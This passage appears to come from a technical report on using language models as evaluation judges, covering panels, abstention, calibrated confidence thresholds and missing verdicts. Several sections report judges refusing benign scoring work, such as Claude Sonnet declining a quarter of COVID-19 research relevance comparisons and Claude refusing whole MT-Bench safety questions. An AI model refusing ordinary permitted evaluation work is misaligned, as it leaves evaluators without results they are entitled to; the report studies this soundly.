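The case for panels is stronger when the alternative is an average judge. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. Kohli also describes the 2024 experiment as a comparison with the average judge, although it compared a panel with GPT-4.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested their Autorubric software by combining Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and LLaMA-3.1-8B by majority vote on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations, with six criteria each. Alone, the three judges matched 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% of the reference labels. The panel matched 57.1%, more than the members' average of 43.6% but less than Gemini alone. LLaMA's kappa was about zero, but it could still decide the verdict whenever the other two disagreed. The test covered only 480 decisions in a single run, and a language model had written the reference labels, so the exact difference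 means little. The panel's overall scores were slightly closer to the reference scores than Gemini's, with a typical error of 0.200 against 0.213.

The pharmacy may not know which judge is best, and using a panel reduces the risk of choosing a poor one. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI. In the 2024 experiment, the best small judge also changed from one set of questions to another, while the panel always came first or second.

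How useful a panel is as insurance against choosing a worse judge depends on the gap between judges. The two best judges on MNLI differed by 1.7 points. Given the average correlation between judges, one would be right and the other wrong on about a quarter of items, so it would take more than 3,000 labelled items for a difference that small to exceed the margin of error. But choosing the worse of the two would lose only 1.7 points. On SNLI, the best judge led the panel by 6.5 points. If one was right and the other wrong about as often as on MNLI, around 230 labelled items would be enough to detect the gap. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough to identify a clearly better judge, and if none stands out, a panel is a reasonable choice.

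### Panels that score on a scale

Panels have done better where judges give marks instead of yes-or-no answers. In *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), models graded 87 German law exam scripts on a scale from 0 to 18. Panels of open models agreed with the expert graders more than their best members did. The gain was up to 0.15 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences most. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law, cites this result in support of taking the median of three judges, though only 16 of the scripts were in public law.

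Averaging suits scales because one judge's harshness can cancel another's leniency, but it cannot remove a preference that all the judges share. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. They held out one person at a time and compared that person's ratings and the judges' ratings with the average of the other two people's. They report the results as angles, which the table converts into approximate correlations.

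| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Task quality concerned requirements that a judge could check. On this criterion, the five judges together did better than a person and better than the best single judge, at about 0.57. On the other two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the average improved but stayed below the human level. The researchers estimate that no number of additional similar judges would close the gap.

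On those two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high. Agreement within a panel is therefore poor evidence that the panel is right. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* cites high agreement among its three judges to support treating their majority verdict as a stable measurement. The verdict may well be stable, but it would also be stable if all three judges made the same mistakes.

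### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these comparisons need a correct label, and people often disagree about what it is. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items. If 55 people say "neutral" and 45 say "contradiction", nine judges that all answer "contradiction" are counted as making nine errors, although nearly half the people gave the same answer. Some of the correlated errors are probably shared minority opinions. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 clearer items.

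The same doubt applies to the confident errors that judges repeated. Jev made 84 of these errors, 72 of them on datasets with several human raters per item, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those 72. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, nearly half the average ratings fell exactly between two levels, so which verdicts counted as correct in those cases depended on the rounding rule.

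Li and colleagues compare the share of judges that picked each answer with the share of people who did, so they don't have to choose one label. By this measure, their 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. This count is more generous than two effective votes because a judge gets some credit for a common minority answer, but it is still far below 32.

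Combining people's labels can also make a judge look better than a person. Averaging removes much of the individual raters' noise, so the average is easier to predict than one rater's opinion. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data on task quality, the judges' correlation with single raters was 0.418, below the 0.474 between pairs of raters. The judges' correlation with the average of all three raters was 0.519, so the same scores would have made them seem better than people.

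In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that a judge can seem better than people on disputed items because of how those items are selected. They reanalysed three software benchmarks, in which people had rated code summaries, commit messages (short descriptions of changes to code) and the readability of code. They held out each rater in turn to get a fair human baseline, and the best judge in each original study fell below it overall. On disputed code summaries, however, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging whether the content was adequate. When the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other raters to select the disputed items, that person also seemed to beat the others. Choosing items because certain raters disagree lowers those raters' measured agreement, but not that of anyone outside the group. Two methods that combine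 several AI agents, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, did not consistently improve on the original single judges.

Studies that test whether a judge could replace one member of a human group avoid some of these problems. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, one of three experts was held out, and a panel's marks were compared with the average of the other two. The panel was closer to that average than the held-out expert was on 34 to 37 of 50 answers, depending on which expert was held out. Baumartz and colleagues found that their best combination of model and prompt could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria without lowering agreement in the group. They chose it from 523 configurations, so some of that success may be luck. Neither result establishes that a panel is better than its best member. If the human raters share a mistake, a judge that agrees closely with them will repeat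 it.

Some criteria, such as whether a response is reassuring enough, can't be checked against a leaflet. For these, the pharmacy should keep each pharmacist's label and compare its judges with a held-out pharmacist before counting the judges' disagreement with the pharmacists as error.

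## Experiments in which judges may decline to answer

Most of the experiments so far required a verdict on every case. Researchers have used two designs to study judges that may decline. In one, the judge may choose to answer "not applicable" or "cannot assess". In the other, the judge always answers, but the software withholds low-confidence verdicts or passes those cases to a stronger judge.

### Judging with the evidence removed

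*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests whether judges notice when a picture or question is missing or unrelated. The judges used a scale from 1 to 10 to score answers to questions about a picture, first with the original picture and question and then after an alteration. The researchers replaced the picture with a black image, deleted the question, did both, or swapped the question or the picture for an unrelated one. A good judge should lower its score after each of these alterations. Four others, such as small changes to the picture's appearance, should not change the score.

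If the score falls from $y$ to $\hat y$, the drop as a share of the largest possible drop is

$$\frac{y-\hat y}{y-1},$$

and a score that rises counts as no drop. A fall from 9 to 5 is therefore 4/8, or 50%.

Lee and colleagues then reran the altered samples with three judges and let them answer "N/A" if the question or response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. The table shows how often each judge gave that answer.

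| Alteration | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| No question | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Black picture and no question | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Unrelated question | 0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated picture | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Each harmless alteration | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–0.5% |

The judges almost never declined when nothing important was missing, so they were not using the option to avoid work. But they often failed to decline when they should have. GPT-5 mini scored 91.2% of the answers about a picture it could not see, and lowered those scores by an average of only 12.3% of the possible amount. Such a judge might well confirm that a response agrees with a leaflet it was never given. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, declined least often overall.

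A low score is more useful than "N/A" when the question is unrelated to the response, because the judge has enough information to see that the response fails to answer it. GPT-5 mini never declined in this situation and lowered its scores by 99.1% of the possible amount.

The scores that judges still gave when they could abstain were often less reliable than those they gave without that option. With both the picture and the question missing, GPT-5 mini's average drop was 33.7% when it had to score everything, but 14.8% among the cases it still scored when it could decline, probably because it declined the cases in which it noticed the problem. Counting each abstention as a full drop would raise the average to about 89% (0.873 + 0.127 × 0.148). The option therefore made the judge better at handling missing evidence, although a measure that leaves out abstentions makes it look worse. LLaVA-Critic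 did not improve on either measure. Its average drop was 42.0% without the option and would be about 39% with abstentions counted as full drops.

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the overall reliability scores, which average all nine alterations, changed little. GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.612 to 0.595, Qwen3-VL's from 0.660 to 0.607 and LLaVA-Critic's from 0.647 to 0.605. They conclude that forcing judges to give a number did not cause the biases they measured. This is convincing for the black picture, where few judges declined, but the average hides the large change when the question was also missing. Instructions helped more with the black picture. When the prompt made GPT-5 mini inspect the question, picture and response in turn, its average drop rose from 11.1% to 37.2%, though its drop for unrelated questions fell from 99.5% to 85.2%.

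### A criterion about recovering from errors

Rao and Callison-Burch compared decision models with language-model judges and offered "Cannot assess / not applicable" on every rating scale. Five judges could choose it, and each answered more than 3,400 questions on the scale-based datasets. Together they declined 129 times, less than 1% of their answers. But 80 of those abstentions were on one criterion with only 25 cases, which asked whether a chatbot recovered from its errors over a whole dialogue.

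| Judge | Abstentions, all criteria | Abstentions on error recovery, out of 25 | Shared with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 28 | 17 | – |
| Decider | 36 | 18 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 | 20 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 14 | 13 |

We calculated the last column from the overlap ratios that Rao and Callison-Burch report. Judges that decline this often would share many abstentions by chance. If each had chosen which dialogues to decline independently of Jev, we would expect overlaps of about 7.5 for Luna, 13.6 for Gemini and 9.5 for DeepSeek. All three actual overlaps are higher, though Gemini's only slightly.

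The abstentions make sense because a chatbot that makes no errors has nothing to recover from. The people who rated these dialogues could also answer "N/A", and did so in 29 of 125 ratings, usually noting that there had been no error. Jev declined on all seven dialogues with at least two "N/A" ratings, seven of the eight with one, and three of the ten with none. Its abstentions therefore largely matched those of the human raters, even though models often disagree about whether a criterion applies.

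Jev answered "No" for the other eight dialogues and was wrong each time, as the human labels were "Somewhat" for four and "Yes" for four. The Decider answered "No" on seven dialogues and was also wrong every time. The labels are averages of the ratings that remained after Rao and Callison-Burch removed the "N/A" answers, so they probably come mainly from people who had seen an error. Those people were judging how well the chatbot recovered from its mistake, but the criterion did not say that it applied only when the chatbot had made one.

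Jev also declined to rate the correctness of eight chatbot replies, most of which contained few facts to check. One was "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." The human annotators, who could not decline, gave six of the eight the top mark. The judge's "not applicable" and the humans' top marks may therefore reflect the same view of these replies.

On the two yes-or-no datasets, the extra option was "cannot assess". The judges were instructed to use it only rarely, for a lack of evidence. None of the five judges chose it on any of the 1,225 questions. The wording may not be the only reason they never chose it, because the criteria and answer formats also differed from those on the scales.

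### Accuracies with different denominators

Rao and Callison-Burch leave abstentions out when they calculate accuracy. The whole-dialogue dataset has nine rating-scale criteria and 25 dialogues, so a judge can give up to 225 verdicts. Jev gave 208 and the Decider gave 202. In a second mode with no option to decline, both gave all 225. The numbers of correct verdicts below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

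| Judge | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy on its own verdicts | Correct out of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, may decline | 208 | 101 | 48.6% | 44.9% |
| Jev, must answer | 225 | 116 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Decider, may decline | 202 | 83 | 41.1% | 36.9% |
| Decider, must answer | 225 | 85 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 214 | 100 | 46.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 204 | 116 | 56.9% | 51.6% |
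| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 211 | 99 | 46.9% | 44.0% |

Gemini seems 5.3 percentage points more accurate than Jev when Jev must answer, but both gave 116 correct verdicts. Gemini's lead comes from declining 21 of the 225 questions, of which Jev got at most one right. On the 204 questions that both answered, their accuracy was nearly identical. The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison. The Decider looks more accurate when it may decline than when it must answer if we divide by the number of verdicts it gave, but slightly less accurate if we divide by all 225 questions.

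Neither denominator is fair to every judge. If we divide by the number of verdicts a judge gives, it can raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions. Dividing by 225 counts a correct "not applicable" as a mistake. When Rao and Callison-Burch test the difference between two judges, they use only the questions that both answered, which treats the judges equally but gives neither any credit for declining correctly. The pharmacy would therefore also need to report coverage and agreement on applicability.

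### How a calibration set yields a guarantee

The second design needs no extra answer, because the software uses the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. Choosing the threshold by guesswork gives no assurance about how many accepted verdicts will be wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) proposed a way to set it with a statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, describe the method, which works as follows for pairs of responses:

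1. People label a calibration set, which should be a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will face.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each case. To measure confidence, the software shows the judge examples of one person's choices before asking for its own, repeats this with examples from other people, and averages the probabilities. The confidence is the average probability of the favoured response.
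3. The software takes the cases above a very high confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagreed with people.
4. It calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck in the sample.
5. It lowers the threshold in small steps until the bound exceeds the permitted error rate, and keeps the last threshold that passed.
6. On new cases, it accepts verdicts above that threshold and withholds or escalates the rest.

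If $n$ calibration cases are above the threshold and the judge is wrong on $k$ of them, the upper bound is the largest error rate $r$ for which

$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, r) \le k) \ge \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, often 10%. With a 10% risk, the bound is the highest error rate that would still produce as few errors as were observed at least 10% of the time.

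Suppose the pharmacy labels 500 pairs and permits 15% errors. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, the judge is wrong on 20 of 200 pairs. The observed error rate is 10% and the upper bound is 13.3%, so this threshold passes. At 0.8 or more, the judge is wrong on 39 of 300 pairs. The observed rate is 13%, but the upper bound is 15.8%, so this threshold fails. If the pharmacy tried no thresholds in between, it would use 0.9 and accept about 40% of new verdicts. With at least 90% probability, the judge would then agree with people on at least 85% of the accepted verdicts.

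This guarantee applies to the average accepted verdict, so the judge could still get every overdose wrong if overdoses were rare. The pharmacy could calibrate a separate threshold for overdoses, but would need enough labelled examples. Even if the judge made no errors, the pharmacy would need at least 15 accepted cases to pass at a permitted error rate of 15%, and at least 45 at a rate of 5%. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration set, so it might not hold after a change of chatbot or a surge in questions about a new medicine.

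### When confidence does not track agreement

The method assumes that people agree with the judge more often when its confidence is higher, but Jin and colleagues found that this is not always true. They trained a small neural network to give higher confidence to verdicts that matched human choices, and compared its scores with the original confidence measure. In each run, Llama3-8B judged first, and doubtful cases went to Qwen2.5-72B and then to GPT-OSS-120B. The software used 500 calibration cases and a target of 85% agreement. The table shows the share of cases that received a verdict and the share of 1,000 runs that met the target on new cases. If a 90% guarantee holds, about 90% of runs or more should meet the target.

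| Dataset | GPT-4, cutoff of 0.85: coverage / success | Original confidence: coverage / success | Trained confidence: coverage / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 74.5% / 0% | 34.1% / 90.8% | 38.4% / 94.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.4% / 0% | 31.0% / 46.9% | 36.9% / 51.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 88.4% / 36.1% | 51.8% / 90.2% | 56.4% / 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 71.2% / 31.8% | 45.8% / 73.6% | 47.6% / 79.2% |

The first method accepts any verdict for which GPT-4's uncalibrated confidence is at least 0.85. It gives the most verdicts but never meets the target on two of the datasets. Calibration helps greatly, and the trained measure improves both coverage and success, but it still falls short on HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless responses) and TL;DR (summaries). Chance in the test sample may cause some runs to miss the target, but it seems unlikely to explain a success rate of only 51.6%. With Mistral-7B and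 Llama3-70B as the first two judges, the trained measure succeeded in 42.8% to 82.1% of runs, below 90% on every dataset.

Confidence becomes even harder to interpret when the judge must choose among many responses, because its probability is spread over more options. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B judge summaries with a single confidence threshold. The share of successful runs fell from 82% with five candidates to 50% with twenty. They propose making a shortlist first. Calibration cases are used to find how many of the judge's top-ranked responses the shortlist must keep to include people's favourite 90% of the time. The method then picks a response from the shortlist only if it is far enough ahead of the others to be right 90% of the time. Together, the two stages aim for 81% agreement (0.9 × 0.9).

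With ten summaries, the two-stage method gave a verdict on 64% of cases and met the target in 95.8% of runs. A single threshold with the same confidence measure gave a verdict on 50% and met the target in 72.6%. Passing undecided cases through three judges, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-OSS-120B, raised coverage to 81% and met the target in 94.2% of runs. The weakest judge settled about a third of the cases that received a verdict. However, the combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist doesn't become less reliable as the second stage grows more confident. The researchers' tests support this assumption, but it is not mathematically guaranteed.

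### Searching for evidence before declining

Sometimes a judge is uncertain because it lacks a fact that it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had a judge first decide from memory whether an answer to a factual question was correct. If its uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the software searched the web, showed the judge the top three results and asked again. The judge declined only if its uncertainty then exceeded a second threshold. The researchers set both thresholds using a calibration set, with an accepted risk of failure of 5%.

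The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers received a verdict from Qwen3-14B, averaged over 100 random splits of 2,000 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | 5% errors permitted | 10% permitted | 20% permitted | 20% permitted, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% | 35% |

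Searching greatly increased coverage on three of the four datasets, but on Natural Questions no threshold made the judge useful at a 5% error rate, and it declined every case. The average error rate stayed at or below the permitted level in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. It also stayed within that level when the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later, although many of the results had changed. The judges' uncertainty rose after 14% to 29% of searches, and the second threshold is meant to catch these cases.

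These error rates are less certain than they look. A small language model decided whether each answer matched the reference, so any mistakes it made are in the labels. The proof also covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the software tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases, so some pairs may pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs tried.

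### Escalating to a stronger judge

When a judge withholds a doubtful verdict, a stronger judge can decide the case instead. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev first and passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6. They fixed the threshold for passing cases on before testing the pipeline on 1,610 pairs of responses. The pipeline sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Errors that both judges make limit how far such a pipeline can beat the better judge, but the aim here was mainly to match an expensive judge for less money.

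The savings shrink when the first judge is less suited to the task. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sets of questions, Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The pipeline matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved a quarter of the cost. The researchers chose the thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each set. They recommend choosing thresholds by a cautious lower bound on the pipeline's performance, because the threshold that looks best on a small sample may do so by chance. With about 100 labels, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

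Escalation cannot help when the first judge is confidently wrong. One measure of this risk is how often a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 being chance. Li and colleagues report 0.84 for Jev on pairs of responses in the same style, but 0.76 when the worse response was more elaborately written. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on rating-scale criteria, Jev's scores were lower, from 0.57 to 0.70 on six datasets and 0.49 on learners' essays. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a confidence threshold that works well for choosing between responses may work poorly for a rubric.

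### Doubt about the answer and inapplicable criteria

Low confidence means that the judge cannot decide between the permitted answers, not that the criterion is irrelevant. If "not applicable" is one of the permitted answers, a judge that gives a probability for each answer can show the difference, as in these invented examples for the criterion about a child's weight.

| Judge's position | Met | Unmet | Not applicable |
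|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether the response asks for the weight | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Sure that the criterion does not apply | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Unsure whether the criterion applies | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

A threshold of 0.9 would withhold the first and third answers and accept the second. A stronger judge may settle the first. The third may need a clearer rule about when the criterion applies, since a stronger judge would have to interpret the same vague wording. Without the "not applicable" option, the judge in the second row might give a confident "met" or "unmet", and the threshold would accept it.

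The experiments cover different parts of this table. MM-JudgeBias tests whether judges notice missing or mismatched evidence, which is closest to "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch give judges one option for both "cannot assess" and "not applicable", but the abstentions on error recovery seem to be mostly about applicability. The guarantees and the live escalation test cover only doubt about the answer, because the judge had to choose a response or decide whether an answer was correct.

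Jev's average probability for "not applicable" was 0.57 on error recovery and 0.11 on the correctness of chatbot replies, but below 0.03 on each of the other 33 rating-scale criteria. These results suggest that the pharmacy could first use this probability to decide whether a criterion applies, then compare the probabilities of "met" and "unmet" to decide whether to trust the verdict. It would need labelled cases to calibrate each step, including some in which the criterion does not apply. Neither step would work for a refusal, which includes no verdict or probabilities.

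## Refusals and missing verdicts in real evaluation runs

Judges also omit verdicts even when they have no option to decline. Most of the evidence for this comes from researchers who found missing verdicts in their own logs.

### One judge's refusals on COVID-19 research

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdicts when the same question is worded differently. In one of their four tasks, a judge read a query about COVID-19 research and picked the more relevant of two passages. Each judge saw 250 such items with the passages in both orders and the instruction in two wordings, for a total of 1,000 calls per judge. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded.

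| Outcome | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of calls not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 583 | 58.3% | 77.6% |
| Refusal | 249 | 24.9% | – |
| Malformed output | 168 | 16.8% | 22.4% |

The paper gives Sonnet's refusal rate as 24.7%, slightly lower than the paper's own counts imply. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts, and the other 23 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, refused none. Sonnet and Opus refused nothing on the other three tasks, which covered general facts, summaries and chatbot responses. The refusals therefore seem to depend on both the judge and the subject.

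Sonnet rarely gave malformed answers when it judged a single text (at most 0.8% on two tasks) but often did when it compared two. On chatbot responses, 43.2% of its answers were malformed, though this figure covers only 44 of 260 comparisons because the researchers ran out of money.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat refusals and malformed answers differently when they calculate how often a judge agrees with itself across wordings. They remove a pair of answers if either is a refusal, because a refusal gives no verdict that could conflict with another. They count a malformed answer as a disagreement, because the judge completed an answer. If they had treated refusal as a third label, a judge that refused everything would have agreed with itself perfectly.

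Refusals left 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs without a comparison. Its agreement across the two wordings would be 48.6% if all 130 had disagreed and 74.6% if all had agreed. These are worst-case bounds like those calculated earlier for pass rates. Sonnet's answers may therefore conflict between about a quarter and half of the time, counting malformed answers as conflicts.

### How rewording changes who answers

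A model or a provider's filter responds to the whole prompt, including the instruction, so a small change in wording may cause a refusal in a borderline case. Dropping refusals can then hide the effect the researchers want to measure. Suppose the pharmacy gives a judge 100 overdose cases in two wordings, and the judge refuses 20 of them in the second wording only. The verdicts on the other 80 might all match. If the pharmacy dropped the refusals, it would conclude that wording makes no difference, even though the second wording led to refusals in a fifth of the cases.

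To detect this, Bellibatlu and colleagues define a refusal discordance rate, the share of pairs in which the judge refused one wording and not the other. Sonnet's counts suggest that such pairs were rare. If the 130 lost pairs are those with at least one refusal, Sonnet's 249 refusals came from 119 pairs in which it refused both wordings and 11 in which it refused one. The content of the passages and queries seems to have mattered far more than the instruction. Some of those 11 differences might have occurred even if the researchers had sent the same wording twice.

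Wording seems to have had more effect on malformed output. Sonnet's malformed rate was 32.7% with one set of instructions and 12.2% with the other. Some instructions demanded "A or B only", but two of the five templates just asked for A or B, so a judge could add an explanation that the software cannot read. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's results on COVID-19 research are not evidence about how wording affects its judgments.

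They also checked whether refusals had distorted the comparison between the three Claude judges, by recalculating the results for only the 187 items that all three had answered in both wordings. The estimated effect of rewording changed by at most 0.008 for any judge. This is reassuring about those 187 items, but the check excludes the other 63.

### Two questions that a judge would not score

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, October 2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model trained to refuse harmful requests. Claude scored the model's responses from 1 to 10 on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, but refused to score any response to two of the six questions in the safety category.

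This happened with all six models in the comparison, which behaved very differently. In another test, one of them refused 97.2% of harmful requests and another refused only 3.2%. The responses to the two questions probably varied just as much, so the questions themselves must have triggered the refusals.

The refusals were easy to miss because the provider returns them as successful requests. The software averaged the four scores it had, and the report did not show that two were missing. When Menezes and colleagues searched their old logs, they found the same refusals in all eight sets of results they had judged with this benchmark. They did not change the averages, because the software had calculated them correctly from the available scores. Their reports now show the number of scored responses beside each average and the number of times the judge refused for each model. They recommend that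 other evaluators also record refusals for each question.

Every model has no score for the same two questions, so the comparison between models is still fair for the remaining four, but it covers less than the category's name suggests. On those four, the new model averaged 9.00 and its closest rival 9.75. If each missing score could be anything from 1 to 10, the six-question average would be between 6.3 and 9.3 for the new model and between 6.8 and 9.8 for the rival.

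Menezes and colleagues could not afford a second judge from another company. But for their larger safety test, with 218 harmful requests, they used a program instead of a judge. It searched the responses for phrases that signal a refusal, and found none in six of the new model's responses. The researchers read those six and found that four were refusals in other words. A simple program can therefore replace a judge that refuses, if the criterion is simple and someone checks the program's results for mistakes.

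### Scores missing from particular criteria

Missing verdicts can also cluster on harmless material. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on feedback that small models had written for dental hygiene students. Each judge scored 1,200 responses on seven criteria, so a complete set had 8,400 scores. Six of the criteria allowed only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so any other value, such as 0.9, was off-scale.

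| Judge | Missing scores | Responses with a missing score | Off-scale scores | Criteria with most missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 137 (1.6%) | 125 (10.4%) | 123 (1.5%) | correctness (57), completeness (50) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 (0.6%) | 53 (4.4%) | 671 (8.0%) | instruction following (25) |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 7 (0.1%) | 7 (0.6%) | 181 (2.2%) | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
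| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

DeShong and colleagues attribute the missing scores to parsing problems. They ran the first three judges on their own hardware at temperature zero, and repeating the failed requests produced the same gaps. They used the other two through chat interfaces, so the zeros in the last two rows may not be comparable.

Gemma's missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts. Correctness and completeness, the two criteria with the most missing scores, are the only ones whose prompts include a reference answer. Gemma also seems to have failed to give a score more often on the worst responses. One of the student models sometimes kept writing until it reached its length limit, usually adding repeated or invented text, which spoiled 35 responses. Gemma gave no completeness score for 5 of those 35 (14%), compared with 45 of the other 1,165 (4%). The numbers are small,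 but Gemma's average seems to leave out some of the responses it would have marked down.

In later comparisons, DeShong and colleagues used only the responses that all five judges had scored on the relevant criterion. For correctness, this left 189 of 200 responses from each of the two student models. The 11 responses dropped from each model could shift its average by up to 0.055, more than the largest gap between the two models under any judge (0.036). The researchers describe this analysis as their check on missing scores, but it removes the affected responses without testing how much they affect the results.

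They rounded off-scale scores to the nearest permitted value, with ties going up, and this changed no judge's average on any criterion by more than 0.015. Bellibatlu and colleagues never round an answer to the nearest label. Under their rule, Qwen3.8-27B's off-scale scores would count as malformed, and its share of unusable scores would rise from 0.6% to 8.6%. A malformed rate therefore depends partly on the software that reads the answers.

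A judge with few missing scores may still judge poorly. Of the three local judges, Granite-4.2-30B had the fewest missing scores, but its ranking of responses was the least similar to those of Claude and GPT. GPT-6.1 Sol had no missing scores, yet it gave every response full marks for instruction following in four of the six test conditions.

### A substitute judge that mislabelled responses

A judge's failure can also look like an ordinary verdict. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse requests about biological research. Three judges labelled each response as compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive (off-topic, cut off or empty).

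Two of the three judges were unavailable for a follow-up test, so the researchers replaced them. One substitute, Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of 2,298 responses as non-responsive, compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two judges. When the researchers read the responses, they found long technical answers. Palmyra had failed to classify them, but each failure appeared as a label for the tested model, so the results table had no gaps.

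The voting rule made this worse because, when all three judges disagreed, the panel took the strictest label, which was "non-responsive". If one judge chose compliance, another chose partial compliance and Palmyra chose non-responsive, the panel's verdict was non-responsive, which the researchers originally counted as a refusal.

The follow-up test measured how a model's refusals change with its system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before the user's request. The table shows the refusal rate of DeepSeek R1, one of the models tested.

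| How the researchers count non-responsive labels | No system prompt | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| As refusals | 93.3% | 77.2% |
| Not as refusals | 15.0% | 31.1% |

In the first row, telling the model to refuse seems to make it refuse less. Weidener and colleagues traced this reversal to Palmyra, which failed most often on long reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 reasoned longest without a system prompt. The reversal disappeared when they counted only direct and indirect refusals for this test. They disclosed the change and published the results under both definitions.

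The narrower definition is probably closer to the truth, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results. It also counts every response with a non-responsive label as a non-refusal. Even if all the other labels are right, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 15.0% to 93.3% without a system prompt, and from 31.1% to 77.2% with the instruction to refuse. The conclusion about DeepSeek R1 therefore depends on the researchers' reading of the responses. Relabeling them with a working judge would have been better.

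The definition of refusal mattered much less in the main test, where only 1.3% of responses were labelled non-responsive. The paper defines its main measure inconsistently, as direct refusals plus non-responsive answers, direct plus indirect refusals, or all three. These definitions give overall rates of 30.4%, 30.2% and 31.5%.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists the main causes of missing verdicts, how an evaluator might recognise them and which remedies are likely to help.

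| Cause | Sign in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Content policy or provider's filter | refusal code, often with an empty answer | a judge from another provider, or a person |
| Parsing | text with no permitted answer | stricter instructions or a more flexible parser |
| Length limit | answers that stop partway, or more failures on long inputs | a higher limit or shorter inputs |
| Interrupted run | a block of missing cases | running those cases again |

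You can't always tell from a refusal code whether the model declined because of its training or a separate filter stopped it. Weidener and colleagues suspect a filter for Anthropic's models. In the follow-up test, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every request in the two riskier groups under all four system prompts. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals in the main test also had the same recorded reason, but this is weaker evidence because the software assigns that reason automatically when a provider filters a response. These models were answering requests, not judging, but a judge behind the same filter would probably be just as hard to unblock with a new instruction. Other models respond strongly to instructions. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the system prompts but refused 86.7% of requests when told to refuse if in doubt, so a cautious system prompt could itself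 make a judge refuse.

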